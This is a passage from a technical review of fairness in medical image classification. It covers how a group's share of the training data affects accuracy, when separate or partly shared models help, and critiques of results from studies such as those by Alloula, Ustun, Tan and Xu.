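$$L_g=\frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g^{p_g}}+\frac{\tau_g^2}{n^{q_g}}+\delta_g.$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training patients in the group and $n$ is the total number. The first term shrinks only when patients are added from that group, while the second shrinks when patients are added from any group. The constant $\delta_g$ is the loss that remains with unlimited data. The other constants determine how large the first two terms are and how fast they shrink, and a developer has to estimate them by training models on datasets of different sizes and group proportions.

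Suppose both exponents are 1 and both groups have $\sigma^2=10$, $\tau^2=50$ and $\delta=0.1$. The hospital can train on at most 1,000 patients, and 10% of the people it serves belong to group B.

| Training patients from group B | Loss in group B | Loss in group A | Average loss over the people served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.250 | 0.161 | 0.170 |
| 250 | 0.190 | 0.163 | 0.166 |
| 500 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

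An equal mix gives the lowest worst-group loss, as minimax fairness requires. The lowest average loss comes from a mix with 25% from group B, well above its share of the population. The first few hundred patients from a group reduce its loss more than the last few hundred, so replacing some group A patients with group B patients lowers group B's loss much more than it raises group A's. Rolf and colleagues likewise conclude that diverse training data can benefit both the small group and the whole population.

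In general, if $\gamma_g$ is a group's share of the population and both groups have the same exponent $p$, the average loss is lowest when

$$n_g\;\propto\;(\gamma_g\,\sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}.$$

With $p=1$ and equal $\sigma^2$, the ratio of group B to group A is the square root of 0.1/0.9, or one to three.

Upsampling copies existing patients, so it changes neither $n_g$ nor $n$ in the formula, which count different patients. By the same formula, if the hospital starts with 900 patients from group A and 100 from group B, adding 100 new patients from group B lowers group B's loss from 0.250 to 0.195. Adding 100 new patients from group A lowers group B's loss only to 0.245.

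The constants are hard to estimate in practice. When Alloula and colleagues fitted the formula to men and women in MIMIC-CXR, one estimate of $\tau$ was 3,137 with a standard deviation of 13,746. They suspect the formula works only for groups that clearly benefit from more of their own data, as all the groups Rolf and colleagues studied did. The formula also predicts an infinite loss for a group with no training patients, although models trained on one sex usually work reasonably well for the other.

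### Can another group's data be better than a group's own?

Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, found a case where a group did better when more of the training data came from it. They trained networks to outline the kidneys, liver and pancreas in CT scans of 1,582 people from two public collections. They trained each network on a single group, which was men, women, people under 50 or people over 70, and kept the training sets the same size within each comparison.

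Accuracy here is the Dice score, which is 1 when the network's outline matches the expert's exactly and 0 when the two do not overlap. In one collection, the network scored about 6% lower on men's kidneys when trained on women than when trained on men. In the other, it scored 1.25% higher on women's left kidneys when trained on men than when trained on women.

Čevora and colleagues suggest that variety in the images matters more than matching the patients' sex. In the collection with the 6% drop, kidney volume had a standard deviation of 80 mL among men and 69 mL among women, so training on men gave the networks a wider range of kidney sizes. The explanation is plausible but rests on little data. They made 64 comparisons by sex and age, and about three would reach the 5% significance level by chance. The networks were also outlining organs, so the result may not apply to diagnosing disease.

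### Should a harder group supply more than half?

When the task is harder for one group, the best training mix may contain more of that group. In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) simulated male and female patients, varied the mix of the two in the training data in steps of 10 percentage points, and gave a growing share of the women in that data the wrong diagnosis. A 50:50 mix was best when the task was equally hard for both sexes. As more of the women had wrong diagnoses, the best mix contained a larger share of women.

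When 25% of the women's labels were wrong, the accuracy gap was 1.3 points smaller with equal shares of women and men in the training data than with 80% women. When 40% were wrong, the gap was 10.6 points smaller with 80% women than with equal shares.

A simple calculation suggests why training on noisy labels takes more patients. Suppose a model has to learn how much more common a disease is among patients with a certain sign than among those without it. If a random share $r$ of the labels is wrong, the difference seen in the labels is multiplied by $1-2r$. Measuring it with the same relative precision then takes about $1/(1-2r)^2$ times as many patients, which is 4 times as many with 25% wrong labels and 25 times as many with 40%. More patients help because random errors average out, but they would not correct a systematic error, such as radiologists regularly missing the disease in women.

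In the simulation, the mix with the smallest gap also had the highest overall accuracy. For two test groups of equal size, the worst group's accuracy is the overall accuracy minus half the gap, so the same mix would also be best under minimax fairness.

Claucich and colleagues then trained networks to detect cloudy areas of the lung in CheXpert, using one X-ray per patient and equal numbers of men and women with and without the finding. The best mix was 40% men and 60% women. This is weak evidence against equal shares, because performance differed little between the sexes under a 50:50 mix. For hair colour in the CelebA portraits, where men did clearly worse under equal shares, the best mix was 80% men, which reduced the gap by 3.4 points and slightly raised overall accuracy.

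In these experiments, a group counts as harder if it does worse when every group has an equal share of the training data. Claucich and colleagues acknowledge that a group could also do worse because its training images are less varied. More importantly, a group can be harder for a reason that adding more of its patients does not address.

In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) drew training sets with controlled mixes of sex and age from 35,884 images of skin lesions. The networks did best for a sex when they trained on patients of that sex, but they did best for younger patients whatever the age mix. If lesions on older skin are harder to classify from an image, training on a larger share of older patients may do little to close the gap between age groups.

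### Eleven mixes in four datasets

Alloula and colleagues compared many kinds of groups within the same datasets to find out why the results vary so much. The tasks were to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, malignant lesions in skin images from HAM10000, and toxic online comments, and to sort coloured handwritten digits into even and odd.

The researchers first trained a base model on a random sample of each dataset. They then divided the remaining data into two groups by one attribute at a time, such as sex, and continued training the model on 11 mixes of equal size, from 0 to 100% of one group in steps of 10 points. They ran each mix nine times and fitted a straight line to the group's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on sick and on healthy patients.

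The slope of the line is the change in accuracy as a group's share rises from 0% to 100%. Slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. The table gives averages over the two groups in each pair, for models in which training could change every layer.

| Groups | Chest X-rays | Skin images |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal and side views | 0.034 | – |
| Portable and fixed scanners | 0.026 | – |
| Source of the images | – | 0.129 |
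| Location on the body | – | 0.082 |
| Sex | 0.004 | 0.058 |
| Age | 0.009 | 0.049 |
| White and non-White patients | −0.003 | – |
| Random halves | 0.000 | −0.010 |

For the chest X-rays, raising one sex's share of the training data from 10% to 50% would add less than 0.2 percentage points to accuracy for that sex. The same increase for one X-ray view would add about 1.4 points to accuracy for that view. The skin results are less precise. When the skin data is split in half at random, the slope of accuracy against training share should be zero, but it was −0.010, with a reported standard deviation of only 0.003. The slopes for sex and age are still well above that noise.

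The near-zero slopes for sex and race help explain why pooled and balanced training so often perform about equally on chest X-rays. If replacing White patients with new non-White patients would hardly change accuracy, repeating the non-White patients already in the data is unlikely to do more.

Different starting points may explain why the results for sex seem to conflict with those of Larrazabal and colleagues. Alloula and colleagues started from a base model already trained on X-rays of both sexes. Larrazabal and colleagues started from a network trained only on everyday photographs, so when their training set had no women, the model was never trained on a woman's X-ray. When Alloula and colleagues also trained models from scratch, the loss was about ten times as sensitive to the mix of training data as when they retrained only the last layer of the base model.

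### Three explanations that are not reliable

Developers often assume that a group will benefit from a larger share of the training data if it was rare in the earlier training data, if the model does poorly on it, or if one diagnosis is much more common in it than the other. Alloula and colleagues checked how strongly each property correlated with the change in a group's loss as its share rose.

| Property of the group | Chest X-rays | Skin images | Online comments |
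|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the base model's data | 0.06 | −0.10 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy of the base model | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Class imbalance | −0.19 | 0.03 | −0.95 |

No property predicted the benefit in all three datasets. In the chest X-ray and comment datasets, groups with lower starting accuracy tended to gain more, and the correlation was significant. The skin dataset had only ten groups, so a correlation there had to reach about 0.63 to be significant. Low accuracy is therefore a reasonable but unreliable sign that a group needs more data.

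### The latent separation hypothesis

Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share of the training data affects how well the model does on that group when the model represents the groups differently. Just before its final layer, a network reduces each image to a list of features, such as 1,024 numbers for the DenseNet-121 used on the chest X-rays. If sick patients have similar features in both groups, and healthy patients do too, then what the model learns from one group also works for the other. If the features differ, the model needs examples from each group.

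A network trained to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones can ignore whether they are red or green, but it has to recognise each digit's shape. Its features differed about twice as much between low and high digits as between colours. Accuracy on low or high digits dropped sharply as their share of the training data fell, while changing the share of each colour hardly affected accuracy. The groups were the same size and equally difficult, so neither size nor difficulty could explain the contrast.

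The distance between groups in this theory is the total variation distance. For two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$, it is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of values $S$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\nu)=\sup_S|\mu(S)-\nu(S)|.$$

Separation between groups is 0 when their distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Alloula and colleagues measure it separately among the sick and among the healthy, so differences in disease prevalence do not count as separation.

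Suppose the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ for both diagnoses, and two classifiers use the same fixed features but have different final layers. Their balanced accuracies in group $a$ then satisfy

$$|\mathrm{Acc}_1(a)-\mathrm{Acc}_2(a)|\;\le\;2\varepsilon+|\mathrm{Acc}_1-\mathrm{Acc}_2|.$$

The proof is short. Each classifier calls patients sick if their features fall in a certain region. Among sick patients, the share in that region differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between group $a$ and the whole population, and the same is true among healthy patients. Each classifier's accuracy in the group is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of its overall accuracy, so the accuracies of two classifiers in the group differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ plus the difference between their overall accuracies.

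If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and the overall accuracies are 80% and 79%, the accuracy in a group can differ by at most 11 points. This limit is loose, since most measured changes were far smaller. The theorem implies that the mix matters little when separation is low, but not that it matters when separation is high.

The measurements also do not fully match the theorem, because Alloula and colleagues calculated the distance for each feature separately and averaged the results. Two groups can be identical on each feature and still differ completely in how the features combine. For example, two yes-or-no features could always agree in group A and always disagree in group B, even though each feature is present in half of each group. So although the averages are a useful index of separation, putting them into the theorem's formula does not give a guarantee.

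The index predicted sensitivity to the mix well. The two were significantly correlated in all three real datasets when Alloula and colleagues retrained only the last layer. The correlations remained positive, between 0.33 and 0.93, when they retrained every layer or started from scratch, which the theorem does not cover. Each dataset had only a handful of attributes, so the exact strength of the correlations is uncertain.

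### Does reducing separation make the mix irrelevant?

To test whether separation causes the sensitivity, Alloula and colleagues added a penalty while training the base model on chest X-rays. The penalty grew with the distance between the average features of frontal and side views, calculated separately for each diagnosis. They measured the results for five attributes, including view and age.

The penalty lowered separation by about 13%, and the average accuracy slope fell from 0.010 to zero. But overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%. Losing almost 6 points to remove a sensitivity of 1 point makes the penalty a poor remedy. The lower accuracy also makes the result harder to interpret, because a model that has learned less about the disease might respond less to any change in its data. Alloula and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

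### Foundation models

In a more practical test, Alloula and colleagues ran MIMIC-CXR images through CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, two foundation models trained on more than a million images each, and measured how far apart the groups' features were. Features differed most between views and between imaging procedures, followed by age groups, ethnicities and sexes. The researchers predicted that balancing would matter in the same order.

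The prediction was largely right. Balancing views or procedures raised average group accuracy by about 2 to 3 percentage points, while balancing sex or race had little effect. Across all attributes, separation correlated with sensitivity to the training mix, with coefficients of 0.60 to 0.95. A developer adapting one of these models would probably gain more from adding portable X-rays than from balancing the numbers of men and women.

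The best mix may also change as data accumulate. In *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets in Medical Imaging*, Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) adapted a chest X-ray foundation model to detect enlarged hearts, using training data from patients under 60, patients 60 and over, or both. With 100 positive training images, average precision over all test patients was 0.60 for the model trained only on younger patients, 0.64 for the one trained only on older patients and 0.54 for the one trained on the mix. With 500, neither single-age model was significantly better than the mixed one.

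Oddly, training on the mix did worse than training on either group alone. The confidence intervals account for chance in the choice of test patients but not in training, so an unlucky training run could explain this. In a similar test on retinal images, training on the mix did at least as well as training on older patients alone at every size.

### Recognising a group is not the same as needing its data

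A related property is subgroup separability, here meaning how easily a patient's group can be identified from the image. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) introduced it to medical imaging. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, start from an identity for the risk of disease $y$ given image $x$:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_a p(y\mid x,a)\,p(a\mid x).$$

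The second factor is the probability that the image comes from group $a$. In the earlier example, an image indicates a 20% risk in group A and a 40% risk in group B. If nothing in the image reveals the group, the best single prediction is 22% when 10% of the training patients are from group B, and 30% when half are. If the image does reveal the group, the model can predict the correct risk for each group whatever the mix, provided it has seen enough patients from each to learn both patterns.

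Jones and Glocker measured separability as the AUROC of networks trained to predict a patient's group. It ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. Groups seem harder to predict from tissue slides than from X-rays. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), the average AUROC across organs was 0.83 for sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for race.

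High separability does not by itself mean that the mix matters. The next table compares it with the slopes from Alloula and colleagues.

| Groups | AUROC for identifying the group | Accuracy slope |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.986 | 0.004 |
| Chest X-rays, race | 0.951 | −0.003 |
| Chest X-rays, age | 0.930 | 0.009 |
| Skin images, age | 0.803 | 0.049 |
| Skin images, sex | 0.723 | 0.058 |

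The two skin studies divided ages at different points, and the skin dataset was much smaller, which may have made its models more sensitive to the mix of patients in the training data. Even so, a network can identify a patient's sex almost perfectly from a chest X-ray and still perform almost no better on that sex when trained on more patients of that sex. Fluid around the lungs probably looks much the same in men and women, so a network can detect it using much the same features in both.

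The situation changes if the groups are labelled differently. Jones and Glocker marked 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy and trained new networks. Where separability was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly for either group, because the networks applied what they had learned from the correct labels to everyone. Where separability was higher, accuracy tended to fall more for the group with wrong labels, because the networks could tell the groups apart and fit each group's labels separately. Stanley and colleagues found the same contrast in their mammograms.

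### How can a developer check in advance?

A developer can estimate whether balancing is likely to matter before collecting or resampling any data. The method of Alloula and colleagues needs a trained model and a set of images with known diagnoses and groups:

1. Run the images through the model and save the features from the layer before the last.
2. Take the sick patients and compare the two groups on each feature, using a histogram with 50 bins. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the bins is the total variation distance. Average it over all features.
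3. Do the same for the healthy patients and average the two results.
4. Repeat the calculation for random groups of the same sizes.

The random groups are necessary because small samples make the distance look too large. If a feature's values were spread evenly over the 50 bins, a group of 60 patients would appear to be 0.36 away from a very large group with the same distribution. With 1,000 patients, the apparent distance would still be 0.09. In the skin dataset, even random groups had a distance above 0.25.

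If a protected group is no further apart than the random groups, changing its share of the training data will probably do little for accuracy, though it could still affect calibration. If the distance is clearly larger, the developer should test whether adding data from that group helps, since separation alone does not prove that it will.

One direct test is to replace half of the group's training patients with patients from other groups and retrain the model several times. In the worked example above, halving group B from 100 to 50 patients would raise its loss by 0.10, while doubling it to 200 would lower it by only 0.05. The effect of halving is therefore easier to detect, and if halving does no harm, doubling is unlikely to help much.

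Both checks depend on how the developer defines the groups. Alloula and colleagues warn that a result for White and non-White patients gives little information about any particular ethnic group in the non-White category. They also warn against using low separation as an excuse not to collect data from marginalised groups. The hospital still needs enough of these patients in its test set to measure how well the model works for them.

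## When does a separate model for each group beat a shared one?

A separate model tends to beat a shared one when the group has plenty of data and the shared model fits it poorly. In medical imaging, these conditions seldom seem to occur together, and partly separate models have usually done better than fully separate ones. A developer can also keep the shared model for any group where it does at least as well as the separate one.

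### How much can groups share?

Between stratified training and a single pooled model lie several kinds of partial pooling.

| Approach | What each group has to itself | What other groups' patients contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified training | A whole network | Nothing |
| Fine-tuning | A whole network | The starting point |
| Weighted data | A whole network | Training examples, at lower weight |
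| Decoupled classifiers | The final layer | The features below it |
| Distillation | A "teacher" during training | The features and one final model for everybody |

The approaches differ in how much the network must learn from the small group alone. *Fair Distillation* (Masroor, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) used an image network with about 11 million parameters, but a separate final layer for one group adds only about 500.

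The term "decoupled classifiers" comes from Dwork and colleagues, who used it for separate models of any type and suggested transfer learning for groups with too little data. In work on images, the term usually means separate final layers on shared features.

### Would each group choose its own model?

Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, proposed two conditions for using separate models. Rationality requires each group's own model to be at least as accurate for that group as the pooled model. Envy-freeness requires it to be at least as accurate for that group as any other group's model. If $R_g(h)$ is the error rate of model $h$ among new patients in group $g$, $h_0$ is the pooled model and $h_g$ is the group's own, the conditions are

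$$R_g(h_g)\le R_g(h_0)\quad\text{and}\quad R_g(h_g)\le R_g(h_{g'})\quad\text{for all } g,g'.$$

The table gives invented error rates for two hospitals. The models at the first hospital meet both conditions, and those at the second do not.

| Hospital | Patients | Pooled model | Group A's model | Group B's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Group A | 12% | 11% | 18% |
| First | Group B | 20% | 24% | 16% |
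| Second | Group A | 12% | 11% | 19% |
| Second | Group B | 20% | 17% | 18% |

At the second hospital, group B's own model makes fewer mistakes on group B than the pooled model does, so rationality holds. But group A's model makes even fewer, perhaps because it was trained on many more patients. The hospital should use group A's model for everyone.

If both conditions hold, patients have no reason to hide or misreport their group. Neither condition limits the gap between groups, which can grow as long as nobody is made worse off.

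Ustun and colleagues constructed an example in which a pooled model fails badly. There are 604 people in group A and 600 in group B, and the same symptoms predict opposite outcomes in the two groups. Separate models have an error rate of 33% in each group. Pooled training fits the slightly larger group, so group B's error rate is 67%. Forcing a shared model to be equally accurate for both groups would give each an error rate of 50%, which is worse for both than separate models.

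### How can a developer test the conditions?

The conditions concern new patients, so low error on the training data is not enough. Ustun and colleagues proved that both conditions hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ if every group has

$$n_g\;\ge\;\frac{64\ln|H|+4\ln(2G^2/\delta)}{\hat\epsilon_g^{\,2}}$$

training patients. Here $|H|$ is the number of candidate models, $G$ is the number of groups, and $\hat\epsilon_g$ is the smallest advantage in training error that the group's own model has over any alternative. With a million candidates, two groups, $\delta=0.05$ and an advantage of 10 percentage points, each group would need about 90,000 patients. This is a worst-case guarantee, so a hospital could often manage with far fewer.

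Their practical method tests the conditions on held-out patients. It starts with the pooled model and splits patients by one attribute at a time, such as sex and then age, so some small groups can keep sharing a model. It discards a set of models if a statistical test shows that any group would do better with another model in the set or with the pooled one. It then picks the remaining set with the lowest worst-group error.

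The test treats a set of models as harmless until the data show otherwise, so it gives small groups little protection. Six groups with six models require 36 comparisons, so an overall significance level of 10% becomes 0.28% for each comparison after the usual correction. At that level, if a small group's own model and the pooled model disagree on ten held-out patients, the test will detect harm only if the group's own model is wrong about all ten.

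Two of their five datasets were medical. For six groups of patients with suspected sleep apnoea, the method used two models, and accuracy rose by 30.8 percentage points in the group that gained most. Fitting a separate logistic regression to each of the six groups raised accuracy by at most 13.7 points over a pooled one. For four groups in a lung cancer dataset, the method used four models and the largest gain was 2.8 points. The test found no violations for the method on either dataset, but it found one for the four separate logistic regressions on the cancer data.

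These are the largest gains in any group, and overall error differed little between methods. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, 2025) later sought similar guarantees for data that do not record patients' groups.

### Can adding group membership to a shared model do harm?

In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) applied the same conditions to shared models that receive group membership as an input. They fitted two logistic regressions, one with sex and age group as inputs and one without, to data from 1,152 people screened for sleep apnoea.

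| Group | People | Error without sex and age | Error with sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Adding sex and age lowered the overall error by 1 point but raised it for young men and older women. These errors were measured on the training data, but Suriyakumar and colleagues report the same effects on test data. The increases amount to one or two more errors among the young men and about three more among the older women, so the example is better evidence that such harm can occur than of how large it is.

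Giving a shared model age and sex as inputs can make it less accurate for one group. Suppose that 25 young men and 25 older women all have a disease, while 24 young women and 27 older men do not. A model that uses neither age nor sex labels everyone healthy and makes 50 mistakes, none of them on young women. A linear model with one weight for being young and one for being female can flag both sick groups but not older men only if both weights are positive. Young women then get the highest score, so the model flags them too. It makes only 24 mistakes, but all of them are on young women.

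Either an interaction between age and sex or separate models would solve the problem, but both need enough patients with each combination of attributes. For the young women, it is simpler to keep using the model that omits group membership. In Khor and colleagues' models for cancer recurrence, adding race also raised net benefit for some groups and lowered it for others.

Whether a group benefits can depend on the measure. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest comparing error rates when the model makes yes-or-no predictions, and calibration error when doctors use its risk estimates.

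### Separate classifiers on shared features

In *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested decoupled classifiers on medical images. They trained a pooled network, then used its features to fit a separate linear classifier for each group. They also developed FairSDE, which gives groups more distinct features and uses the pooled model for any group that does better with it. The table shows worst-group AUROC, averaged over three runs.

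| Dataset and grouping | Pooled | Decoupled | FairSDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (skin), sex | 0.8278 | 0.8220 | 0.8348 |
| HAM10000 (skin), age | 0.7513 | 0.7373 | 0.7603 |
| MIMIC-CXR, sex | 0.8153 | 0.8162 | 0.8192 |
| MIMIC-CXR, race | 0.8170 | 0.8189 | 0.8217 |
| Harvard-GF (glaucoma), sex | 0.8054 | 0.8421 | 0.8120 |
| Harvard-GF (glaucoma), race | 0.7813 | 0.8044 | 0.7861 |

Decoupled classifiers did worse than pooled training on HAM10000 but clearly better on Harvard-GF. Tan, Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to Harvard-GF's balanced groups. The dataset has the same number of samples from each of three racial groups and almost equal numbers of men and women, so no classifier has to learn from a small group.

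Balance is probably only part of the explanation. The sexes are also nearly balanced in MIMIC-CXR, where decoupling raised worst-group AUROC by just 0.001. Enough data keeps a separate classifier from doing much worse than the shared one, but it can do better only if it also learns a pattern that the shared one missed.

The gain on Harvard-GF is also surprisingly large. With patients grouped by sex, overall AUROC rose from 0.816 to 0.844, although only the final layer had changed. Some of this gain may come from retraining the final layer rather than from giving each group its own. Retraining one shared final layer in the same way would separate the two effects.

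Training a separate classifier for each racial group raised worst-group AUROC by 0.023 but widened the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 0.066 to 0.072. The separate classifiers are therefore better than the pooled model under minimax fairness, but worse if fairness is measured by the gap.

Unlike adversarial training, which hides group membership, FairSDE rewards the network for features that reveal it and for giving similar features to patients with the same group and diagnosis. If the latent separation hypothesis of Alloula and colleagues is right, this should make each group more dependent on its own data, so it is important to have the option of keeping the pooled model. FairSDE beat pooled training in all six rows, but only by 0.004 to 0.009.

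### Choosing the better model for each group

To raise worst-group AUROC, FairSDE compares each group's specialised model with the pooled one on validation patients from that group and keeps the better model. In three runs on Harvard-GF with patients split into two groups by sex, two of the six choices were wrong on the test set.

The selection method sometimes picked the model with the slightly lower test AUROC. In the first run, it chose the specialised model for the better-served sex (0.837, against 0.838 for the pooled model). In the second, it kept the pooled model for the worse-served sex (0.800, against 0.804 for the specialised model). Both groups still gained on average over the three runs.

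Such mistakes are likely when the models are close. If one model is truly better by 0.005 and the validation comparison has a standard error of 0.01, the developer will choose the wrong one about 31% of the time. If the true difference is 0.03, this will happen about once in 740 times. Validation protects a group against large losses but cannot rule out small ones. This protection also depends on future patients resembling the validation patients.

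Tan, Wang and colleagues also tried a rule that minimises the gap between groups without making any group worse off than under pooled training. In the third run, the rule kept the pooled model for the better-served sex, with an AUROC of 0.820, although the specialised model reached 0.831. The gap was smaller only because that group did not get the better model, and this did not benefit the other group.

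### Which other patients should a group's model learn from?

Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking fairness in medical imaging*, tested how useful each group's images are to the other. They used Fitzpatrick-17k, a dataset of 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions, and grouped its six skin types as light (1 to 3) or dark (4 to 6). They trained the same network on different combinations of skin types.

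Accuracy on light skin was highest after training on skin types 1 to 4, without the two darkest types. It was 2.1% higher than after training on all types. The difference was statistically significant, but it probably overstates the benefit because the test compared the best of several combinations of skin types with the full dataset.

A model trained only on light skin was more accurate on dark skin than one trained only on dark skin, probably because the light-skin training set was much larger. A separate model for dark skin would therefore fail the envy-freeness condition, since patients with dark skin would be better off with the light-skin model.

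Xu and colleagues' method, SPARE, trains one model per group on everyone's images, but it weights each image individually instead of including or excluding whole skin types. To set the weights for group A's model, it needs a diagnostic classifier trained on group A and a second network that predicts a patient's group.

For each image, SPARE estimates the smallest change to the pixels that would alter each network's prediction. The change needed to alter the diagnosis is $d_c$. A small value means that the image is close to the border between diagnoses, where Xu and colleagues expect it to be most informative. The change needed to make the image look as if it came from group A is $d_g$, which is zero if it already does. The weight is

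$$w=e^{-d},\qquad d=\alpha d_c+(1-\alpha)d_g.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, an image with $d_c=0.2$ and $d_g=0$ gets a weight of 0.90. An image equally close to the diagnostic border but with $d_g=1.4$ gets 0.45.

The next table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of cases it finds. The second dataset, ISIC 2019, has 25,331 images of skin lesions.

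| Dataset and group | Pooled | Group-specific, own data | Separate classifiers, shared layers | SPARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick-17k, light skin | 0.449 | 0.453 | 0.459 | 0.488 |
| Fitzpatrick-17k, dark skin | 0.490 | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.517 |
| ISIC 2019, younger patients | 0.743 | 0.749 | 0.752 | 0.780 |
| ISIC 2019, older patients | 0.758 | 0.762 | 0.758 | 0.796 |

SPARE had the highest score for every group, and did so again with a different network. The scores are averages of three runs, reported without a measure of spread. Models trained on each group's own data barely beat the pooled model, so most of SPARE's advantage seems to come from how it uses the other group's images.

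The theory behind SPARE supports only part of the weighting rule. Xu and colleagues limit the extra error in the target group, compared with the best possible model for it, by

$$\sum_i \ell_i\,\big|P_w(i)-P_0(i)\big|+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n_w}}+c.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on image $i$, $P_w(i)$ is its share of the weighted training data, $P_0(i)$ is its share of the target group's data, $n_w$ is the effective sample size and $c$ is a constant. The first term is the bias from including patients unlike those in the target group, and the second falls as the weights bring in more data. An image from outside the group adds less to the limit when the model's loss on it is low. Yet SPARE gives more weight to images near the diagnostic border, where mistakes are more likely.

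The experiments also suggest that similarity to the target group matters more than closeness to the diagnostic border. Weighting by similarity alone gave F1 scores of 0.473 for light skin and 0.508 for dark skin, while weighting by closeness to the border alone gave 0.466 and 0.495. Combining the two still worked best. Giving every image in a group the same weight worked less well, with scores of 0.457 and 0.495.

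Groups may benefit from models that are only partly separate. When the two models shared about half their layers, the F1 score for light skin was 0.479, compared with 0.488 for fully separate networks. For dark skin, both versions scored 0.517, but all three published measures are identical to three decimals, so one set may be a copying error.

### When the pooled model starts far behind

Most of the gains so far have been small, but so were the gaps between groups. In *Fairness in Cardiac MR Image Analysis*, Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues (2021) studied a task with much larger gaps. They trained networks to outline the heart in MRI scans of 5,903 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. About 80% were White, and the smallest of the six racial groups had 87 members.

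They compared a pooled network with four alternatives. The first used batches with equal numbers from each group. The second trained a network on everybody for 500 passes through the data, then fine-tuned a copy for each group for 500 more. The third downsampled the dataset to 87 people per group. The fourth trained a second network alongside the segmentation network to recognise each person's race. This approach helped the smaller groups less than balanced batches or fine-tuning did. The table gives Dice scores (1 is a perfect match) for the pooled network and the first three alternatives.

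| Group | Pooled | Balanced batches | Fine-tuned per group | Downsampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.935 | 0.909 | 0.911 | 0.793 |
| Mixed | 0.845 | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.810 |
| Asian | 0.889 | 0.937 | 0.933 | 0.804 |
| Black | 0.859 | 0.931 | 0.922 | 0.798 |
| Chinese | 0.838 or 0.876 | 0.944 | 0.930 | 0.808 |
| Other | 0.857 | 0.935 | 0.931 | 0.807 |

The paper gives two different pooled scores for Chinese participants, but whichever score is used, balanced batches and fine-tuning greatly improved results for all five smaller groups.

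Puyol-Antón and colleagues consider fine-tuning the fairest of their proposed remedies because its scores varied least between groups. But balanced batches scored higher than fine-tuning for every group except White people, and the two methods' worst-group scores were almost the same, at 0.909 and 0.911. Downsampling was a clear case of levelling down, because it produced the smallest gaps of all but the worst outlines for every group.

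White patients scored lower with both of the more successful remedies than with pooled training. Balanced batches might lower their score by giving them less weight. The drop after fine-tuning is harder to explain, since White patients already made up most of the pooled data and their network then trained only on them. A hospital could avoid the loss by using the pooled network for White patients and the one trained on balanced batches for everyone else. Every group would then score at least 0.931.

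These results are less certain for the smaller groups. The test set was a random tenth of the data, so it would contain only about nine people from a group of 87. The race gaps are also much larger than those in the chest X-ray benchmarks, so the results are a poor guide to what separate models can achieve when the pooled model already works about equally well for everyone.

### Separate teachers, one student

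Distillation uses group-specific models during training but gives the hospital a single model that does not need to know a patient's group. Masroor and colleagues first train a shared network with a loss that gives more weight to difficult images and badly served groups. They also use CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. They then freeze the features and train a new final layer, the teacher, for each group.

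Finally, they train the student, a single new final layer for all patients. Its loss is a weighted sum of two terms: the difference between its prediction for a patient and that of the teacher for the patient's group, weighted 0.95, and the loss on the true labels, weighted 0.05.

Worst-group AUROC averaged 0.808 for pooled training and 0.905 for the student across 11 combinations of dataset and grouping. The method changes several things at once, so the next table shows AUROC after each stage on two datasets, with patients grouped by sex.

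| Model | HAM10000, women | HAM10000, men | PAPILA, women | PAPILA, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.883 | 0.896 | 0.845 | 0.827 |
| Shared network with new loss and CutMix | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.947 | 0.919 |
| Women's teacher | 0.959 | 0.930 | 0.952 | 0.890 |
| Men's teacher | 0.948 | 0.951 | 0.903 | 0.984 |
| Student | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.951 | 0.986 |

Masroor and colleagues achieved about 62% of their total gain in worst-group AUROC on HAM10000, and 74% on the small glaucoma dataset PAPILA, before they trained any teacher models.

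Some of the later gains may not come from specialisation. On HAM10000, the men's teacher, whose final layer was trained only on men, raised AUROC for women from 0.928 to 0.948. Retraining the final layer seems to help in itself, as it may have on Harvard-GF. The student also did about as well as each group's own teacher, so men and women do not seem to need very different final layers for this task.

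On PAPILA, each teacher did worse than the shared network on the other sex, as one would expect from specialised models. But PAPILA is so small that differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

### What works when a group has only 60 sick patients?

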